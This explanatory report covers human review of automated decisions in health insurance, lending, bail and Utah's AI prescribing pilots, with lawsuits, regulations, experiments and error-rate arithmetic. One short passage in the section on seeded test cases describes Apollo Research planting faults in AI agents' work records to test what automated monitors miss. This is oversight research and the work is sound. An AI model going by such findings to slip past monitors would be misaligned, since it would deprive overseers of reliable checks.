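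Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the AI-denial lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

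The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended, and that employees who departed from it risked being fired. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out these allegations without ruling on whether they are true. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by STAT, a health news outlet, that managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee who let one patient stay longer would have to send another home earlier to meet it.

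A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes who makes them. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If they cannot tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

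If naviHealth works as described, software never issues a denial, but it could still influence one. A coordinator who expects a 20-day stay may approve 20 days and refer the case on the 21st, so the software's estimate would determine when a doctor first considers ending the care. How much this matters depends on whether the doctors see the estimate and how often they approve the cases they receive.

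In February 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs pursue their claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, but dismissed their other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, on care coordinators' pay and discipline, and on oversight by the company's internal AI Review Board (*Order*, 2026). The order left open whether nH Predict plays any part in coverage decisions.

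The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing alone does not show that the software caused the increase, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

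### Appeals as an escalation route

An appeal is a form of escalation that the customer has to start. In Medicare Advantage, a patient first appeals to an independent review organisation and can then ask it to reconsider. The next levels are an administrative law judge and then the Medicare Appeals Council. In the meantime, a patient in a nursing facility may have to pay for the care or leave.

The plaintiffs allege that when patients won an appeal, UnitedHealth promptly issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the final stage so that none could reach a court. The judge had to assume that these allegations were true, and he allowed the plaintiffs to sue without finishing the appeals.

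Van Terheyden appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for his blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside the company overturned the decision, and Cigna paid.

His success corrected one bill but did not by itself fix any fault in the list. Appeals could reveal such a fault, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would challenge a PxDx denial.

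### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say that over 90% of the company's claim denials are overturned when patients appeal, which posts on social media have restated as a "90% error rate" for the AI. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs also say in their complaint that about 0.2% of patients appeal. PBS reported the same share for 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021, so the 0.2% figure may describe health insurance in general rather than nH Predict.

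The US health department's inspector general examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. For appealed denials that naviHealth had issued, the reversal rate was 97%.

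Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the other denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one confirms a correct denial, the error rate for all denials is

*e* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

The reports give *a* and *r*, but nobody has measured *u*. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

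| Out of 10,000 denials | Inspector general's figures | Complaint's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Patients appeal | 1,800 | 20 |
| Appeals succeed | 1,710 | 18 |
| Error rate if all other denials were right | 17.1% | 0.18% |
| Error rate if 20% of the others were wrong | 33.5% | 20.1% |
| Error rate if all the others were wrong | 99.1% | 99.98% |

The complaint's figures are compatible with almost any error rate. The inspector general's figures are more informative. They show that insurers reversed about one denial in six, which suggests an error rate of at least that much even if all the other denials were correct. But they don't measure nH Predict's accuracy, because they cover admission decisions by many insurers, while nH Predict mostly estimates how long a patient should stay.

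Patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases or doctors with time to help, though some of the sickest patients may have good cases and be unable to pursue them. A reversal does not always mean the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have sent missing records with the appeal, or the insurer may have given in to avoid the cost of a dispute.

Appeal outcomes also vary by type of care. Insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

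An insurer could estimate *u* by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. The inspector general recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, address whatever breakdowns in the first reviews were causing so many reversals. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation outright.

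AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general's reports ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-hospital care, according to Connole. Those variations give insurers a reason to check requests before paying, but they do not explain why insurers reversed their denials in 95% of these appeals.

### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Under a California law that predates the Cigna lawsuit, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the case, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California judge noted that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients allege, could not even have overseen the algorithm. A signature was not enough, as is also true under the European test of a real human decision.

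Newer rules deal with software more directly. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS explained that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must first look at the patient's condition. California's SB 1120 applies a similar principle to insurers under state law, and several other states have followed with different wording.

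| Rule | In force from | Main limit on denials for medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | January 2024 | The insurer must consider the individual patient, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial |
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a licensed clinician must decide |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
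| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement |

The differences in wording could decide a case. In Nebraska, an insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches might argue that AI was not the "sole basis" because a doctor also approved them. That argument would be much harder in Arizona, where the director must review each denial individually. Arizona's law also avoids disputes about what counts as AI, since a director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The Texas law might cover software that only picks out cases for a doctor to refuse, depending on how broadly regulators read "partly".

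None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per doctor. To find out whether a doctor actually reviewed a case, regulators have to look at records such as Cigna's monthly counts.

State laws also leave large gaps. Federal standards override most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not have protected the patients in the UnitedHealth case even if they had lived in California. State insurance law largely does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves rather than buying insurance.

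#### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin covers all types of insurance, not just health. It states that existing laws on unfair practices already apply to decisions insurers make with AI, and that each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems.

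The commissioners expect an insurer's controls to match the possible harm to consumers. That harm is judged partly by how far people are involved in the final decision, which gives insurers a reason to exaggerate human involvement, just as the OCC's risk tiers give banks one. The commissioners can check by requesting the insurer's documents during an investigation or examination. They also expect the programme to cover a system's whole life, including its retirement, and contracts with suppliers to provide for audits where appropriate. The bulletin does not require that a clinician make any of the decisions.

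### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. In 2023 it reviewed fewer than 400,000 approval requests, while Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 50 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of these reviews in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS planned to run the pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), for six years.

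Technology companies review advance requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Their software may approve a request on its own, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, or provide the treatment anyway and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay. Doctors who skip the advance request have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays.

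This split lets the software decide alone only where its mistakes are least likely to hurt a patient. If it approves a knee operation that meets none of Medicare's criteria, the programme usually loses money, though the patient may also undergo unnecessary surgery. A wrong refusal can leave someone in pain, but a clinician has a chance to prevent that refusal. Reviewers also save time because they do not have to read the straightforward approvals.

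UnitedHealth describes a similar division between its coordinators and its medical directors, and the same weakness could appear in WISeR. WISeR's clinicians see only the requests that the software has not approved, so they may come to expect that each one should be refused. CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from care that their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A company therefore earns more when its clinicians refuse more requests, and it also decides how much time they get for each one.

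## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a model's errors

People who review a model's outputs can catch its errors, but they can also overturn outputs that were right. Researchers have measured both effects in experiments and in real loan decisions and bail hearings, and the reviewers often did worse than the model alone. Laws that require a clinician or a clerk to review a model's output assume that careful review will catch the errors.

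### When a second look adds errors

Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and review helps only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

If *e* = 5%, *d* = 40% and *f* = 3%, a model that makes 10,000 decisions gets 500 wrong, and reviewers correct 200 of them. They also overturn 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%, even though the reviewers leave 97% of the correct decisions alone.

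For yes-or-no decisions, this condition means that more than half of overrides must be right. Here only 200 of 485 (41%) are. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors would break even if they overturned 2.1% of the correct decisions. If the model improved to a 1% error rate, they could overturn no more than 0.4%, so a better model is harder for reviewers to improve on.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a health insurer may think wrongly refusing treatment is at least twice as bad as wrongly paying for it. It could then justify keeping these reviewers if the 200 errors they correct are mostly wrongful refusals and the 285 they add are mostly wrongful payments.

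### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy played the applicants. To imitate work, each added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To imitate borrowing, each received 100 points, which the researchers tripled, and chose how much of the 300 to pay back.

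The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. Human resources staff chose whom to hire, and bank staff chose whom to lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to receive no advice, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. They told participants which AI was advising them and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

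The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| Professionals and advice | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result of the applicants the AI recommended |
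|---|---|---|
| Bank staff, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Bank staff, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Bank staff, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Human resources staff, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Human resources staff, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Human resources staff, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Professionals without AI did no better than random choice, and access to AI did not improve their results. The AI's lead may be exaggerated, because the researchers did not test it on separate applicants.

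The advice still affected whom professionals chose. Without AI, they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, and applicants from the professional's own country had an advantage of about 3.5 percentage points. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not German professionals' bias against Italians. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. A model's advice can therefore do harm even if reviewers reject most of it, because its small effects are always in the same direction.

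The published accounts differ on how the generic AI affected women. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says that the AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. In the full report's detailed results, the preference shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and did not rate it as fairer. Their self-reported reliance on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. A bank may therefore learn very little about how much its reviewers rely on a model by surveying them.

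The researchers then interviewed 13 participants and held workshops with seven of them, all Italian. Participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also doubted that an AI could judge an interview, and some thought the experiment left out information they would normally use. In separate workshops, outside experts and Commission policymakers wanted institutions to check the outcomes of decisions made with AI, as well as compliance with rules.

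### Radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions

Radiologists in a simulated test accepted bad advice, unlike the Joint Research Centre's participants, who had rejected good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this test by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

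| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate with 30% wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the review formula to the test, in which 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. They caught nearly half of the wrong suggestions but lost most of that gain by overriding correct ones.

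The two experiments may have produced such different results because the radiologists had just seen ten good suggestions in a row, while the bankers and recruiters never learned whether the AI was right.

### Overrides in real decisions

#### Bail judges

In many American courts, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines the decisions of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city.

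Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes from the records of judges who released more defendants. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for being lenient.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

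The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

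#### Loan officers

Review has gone better in lending. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend and at what interest rate. A randomly assigned loan officer then talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

The researchers estimate that loans approved in 2024 earned more on average under the officers' terms than they would have under the AI's. The estimate excludes applicants whom the officers refused, so it does not measure how many of them would have been good borrowers. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

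Officers added more profit when they recorded what they had learned in conversation, such as the borrower's business prospects or whether relatives would help. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, each such sign of local knowledge was associated with roughly 200 to 450 yuan of extra profit. Signs of conflicting incentives, such as a shared home town or an officer who had approved fewer loans than colleagues, were associated with losses of about 600 to 1,000 yuan, and signs of fatigue or distrust of the AI with losses of about 200 to 1,400 yuan.

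In a randomised experiment with companies that sell on credit, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of the companies more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation. Chen and colleagues report that credit risk fell further in that half, particularly for private clients without social media accounts. The automated system probably had the least information about those clients.

In another field experiment, loan officers and an accurate algorithm together did better than either alone. The researcher Tian Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, and that officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Only some officers were shown the main reasons behind the algorithm's recommendations. They did not override much more often than the others, but their overrides were more often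 right because they noticed when the reasons contradicted each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones.

Reviewers can also be useful without correcting anything. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it.

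### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If reviewers mostly do harm by overturning correct decisions, an institution can avoid sending them cases that the model probably got right. Suppose it refers only the 1,500 cases out of 10,000 about which the model is least certain, as the hypothetical lender does, and the reviewers are as skilled as before. Those 1,500 cases contain 300 of the 500 errors.

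| Cases people review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.00% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 285 | 5.85% |
| 1,500 chosen at random | 30 | 43 | 5.13% |
| The 1,500 least certain | 120 | 36 | 4.16% |

The same reviewers now reduce errors because the model is wrong in one in five of their cases, rather than one in 20. They would remove as many errors as they added even if they overturned 10% of the correct decisions they saw. They also have more time for each case, so they might catch a larger share of the errors.

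The gain from human review depends on whether the model's uncertainty is higher on the cases it gets wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

Nobody reviews the remaining 200 errors, which the model makes with confidence, so the institution still needs to sample cases outside the referral band.

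In an experiment with professional radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve accuracy on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

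The shares *d* and *f* can also change with the model. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction looked confident. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI gives people less reason to pay attention, so the combined result can get worse as the AI improves. Institutions should therefore measure their reviewers again after upgrading a model.

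### What laboratory tasks leave out

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about €4 to €6 on average from their choices, and nobody could sue or dismiss them for a bad one. They each made only 12 decisions, so the experiment could not show what happens when reviewers make hundreds a day, as alleged in Cigna's PxDx denials.

Liability can make people follow a model more closely. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges had less to fear from a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. A loan officer who can blame the score may behave the same way, but a volunteer in an experiment isn't held responsible for mistakes and so has no reason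 to shift blame.

Career pressure also affects whether reviewers follow a model's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

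Laboratory results can also exaggerate people's dependence on AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against copying, but the comparison did not measure whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

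An institution therefore has to test its own reviewers in their normal working conditions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends recording near misses and checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

### Seeded cases, first judgements and feedback

#### Seeded test cases

An institution can estimate *d* by slipping cases with known errors into the normal queue, as the hypothetical motor insurer could do with false bills. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist that covers only whether overseers have been trained and have a stop button. The checklist is easier to complete, but reviewers could pass it without ever catching an error.

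Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing whether they catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

Few experiments have yet tested whether human reviewers catch a model's errors. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research has planted faults in records of AI agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle the cases those monitors pass on.

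Seeded errors measure only *d*, so the institution also needs cases it knows to be correct, and it needs many more of them. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If they overturn 12 of 400 correct cases, or 3%, the true overturn rate could be between about 1.3% and 4.7%. In the opening example, review breaks even when reviewers overturn 2.1% of correct cases. That is within the range, so the institution still would not know whether its reviewers were helping. It would need about 1,400 correct cases to tell.

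#### A judgement before the output

A reviewer can also record her own decision before she sees the model's output. The institution can then count how often the output improved her decision and how often it made it worse. A radiologist who has already written down a rating should also be less likely to move towards a wrong suggestion.

The radiology results suggest that this remedy is limited, because a reviewer who judges first still has to combine her view with the model's, and that is where Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists went wrong. She also has to read the whole file before she can form a view, so the method suits 1,500 referred cases much better than all 10,000.

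#### Reasons and feedback

Showing reviewers the model's reasons has mixed results. It helped in Lu's lending experiment. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a second field experiment, at an Asian microloan company, in which loan decisions improved and gender bias fell when officers had both plenty of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. In medicine, however, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis may only make it more convincing, whereas loan officers can act on a contradiction they spot in the model's reasons.

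Feedback on results also has side effects. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly judging its loan officers on how many of their approved loans defaulted, as well as how many they approved. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned from borrowers and that conflicting incentives did less damage, but that fatigue and distrust of the AI did more.

A default rate also combines the officer's mistakes with the model's. To help officers learn when to override, a lender would have to show each officer how their own overrides turned out. If an override was a refusal, the lender would have to lend to a few of the refused applicants anyway to find out whether they would repay.

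## Utah's prescribing pilots: widening a system's authority in stages

An institution that cannot review every output indefinitely can start by reviewing all of them, then review fewer as the system builds up a good record. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In one pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. In the other, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health starts patients on acne treatment.

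Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one product and a limited time through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The agency that regulates the activity, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Division promises not to act against the company for doing what the agreement describes, but other laws still apply.

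### Doctronic: renewing existing prescriptions

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the first pilot. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The AI may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*, adds that the pilot excludes injectable drugs, stimulants for attention-deficit disorders and drugs for pain management, although the agreement's list includes ibuprofen and naproxen.

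The system screens each person who applies; the agreement names no excluded groups of patients. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a prescription records service, for a newer prescription. Patients then answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.

The system must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can refer a renewal too, and they can see that it came from an AI.

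Each month Doctronic tells the state how many requests the AI approved and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Some harm may therefore go unreported, because a patient who ends up in an emergency department may never tell Doctronic.

Doctronic is responsible for operating the system, and patients keep every legal remedy they had before. Each renewal lists a clinician as the prescriber, and the Division will not discipline that clinician if this was their only part in the renewal.

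Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Otherwise it lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Doctronic must give the state a final report within 30 days of the agreement ending, but the agreement does not require a plan for patients who still need renewals. A patient who received a 30-day renewal just before the pilot closed would have a month to find a prescriber, perhaps in a county with very few.

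### Nolla Health: starting acne treatment

Nolla's AI has a narrower job, but it makes the first prescribing decision itself. Patients answer a medical questionnaire and photograph their faces from five angles. The app scores the acne's severity and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

Only adults with mild to moderate acne can take part in the pilot. It excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, and it also excludes all oral drugs and isotretinoin, a powerful acne medicine, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The system refers a patient to a physician if it lacks confidence in a recommendation. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that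 patients also have weekly check-ins and that those who are not improving go to a clinician.

Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, along with how often its AI and the reviewing physicians agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement runs for 12 months from launch, and HealthDay reports that the state could renew it for two more years. It can end early if the law changes and the parties cannot agree on an amendment.

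Both companies move from reviewing every prescription to reviewing a sample.

| What physicians do | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 400 |
| Review a sample afterwards | 5–10% a month | At least 10% |

Accounts of Nolla's last stage differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes a monthly one.

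Nolla also has to pass two tests before each reduction in oversight, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should go straight to a physician. Doctronic's agreement calls for similar measurements but sets no pass mark. Utah's stages reduce human review when the AI's record looks good, unlike the Financial Stability Board's approval triggers, which bring people in when an agent's action looks risky. Utah's approach therefore depends heavily on how much the record can show about the AI's performance.

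### What a clean record shows

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no serious error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 3%, a clean run of 100 cases has a probability of 0.97^100, or a little under 5%. Higher rates make a clean run even less likely. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

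*p*max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without a serious error | Pilot and stage | Highest compatible error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, end of first stage | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | Doctronic, end of first stage | 1.2% | 119 |
| 500 | Nolla, end of second stage | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, end of second stage | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate could be far lower than these ceilings, or zero. But Nolla can reach its final stage, in which most prescriptions get no review, even if no one can rule out a serious error in one patient in 170.

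Evidence from before the launch could lower the ceiling. Fadul said Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of internal tests. If both figures describe the same tests, the AI disagreed with doctors in up to 400 cases, and the figures do not show how many of those disagreements were serious.

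The 95% agreement test is also weak with only 100 cases. An AI whose true agreement rate is 96% would fail by chance about one time in five, and an AI whose true rate is 92% would pass about one time in five.

Doctronic has more patients but spreads them over many more drugs. If demand were equal, 1,250 patients would give six or seven per drug, and finding no errors in seven patients is compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. In practice a few popular drugs will account for most renewals, and some drugs may reach the sampling stage with no cases at all. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. That would be a much better test, because the list has nine classes and the first stage would therefore cover 2,250 prescriptions. However, the agreement refers only to the first 250 patients.

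A clean record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Doctronic plans regular updates and wants to use clinical outcomes to train the AI, but the agreement doesn't require an updated system to return to the first stage.

### Rare harms and late harms

Suppose Nolla's AI makes a serious error in one patient in 2,000. There is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be affected, so the pilot would probably pass every stage. If 20,000 people then used the app, about ten would suffer such an error. A 10% sample would have a 35% chance of missing all ten. With a 5% sample, the minimum under Doctronic's agreement, that chance would be 60%.

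Even when the sample does include an error, the patient has already received the drug, so the review mainly protects later patients.

Harms that appear late can also get through, because the stages end after a set number of patients, regardless of how long anyone has been taking the medicine. If 50 people joined Nolla each week, the 500th would join in the tenth week, so a side effect that took 12 weeks to appear would not yet have shown up in anybody. The state could address this by also requiring a minimum follow-up period.

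Even a physician who read every case carefully would miss some errors, because the physician sees the same information as the AI. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. A patient whose blood pressure has risen may feel well and truthfully say so. If the AI then renews the drug and the reviewing physician agrees, the case counts towards the agreement rate.

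In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), officials considered whether Doctronic should have to see the health record kept by a patient's regular doctor. They weighed the advantages against the information that prescribers across the country routinely have when they renew a drug. This comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but reviewers who lack the record cannot find the errors it would have exposed, even if they read every case.

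### Results so far

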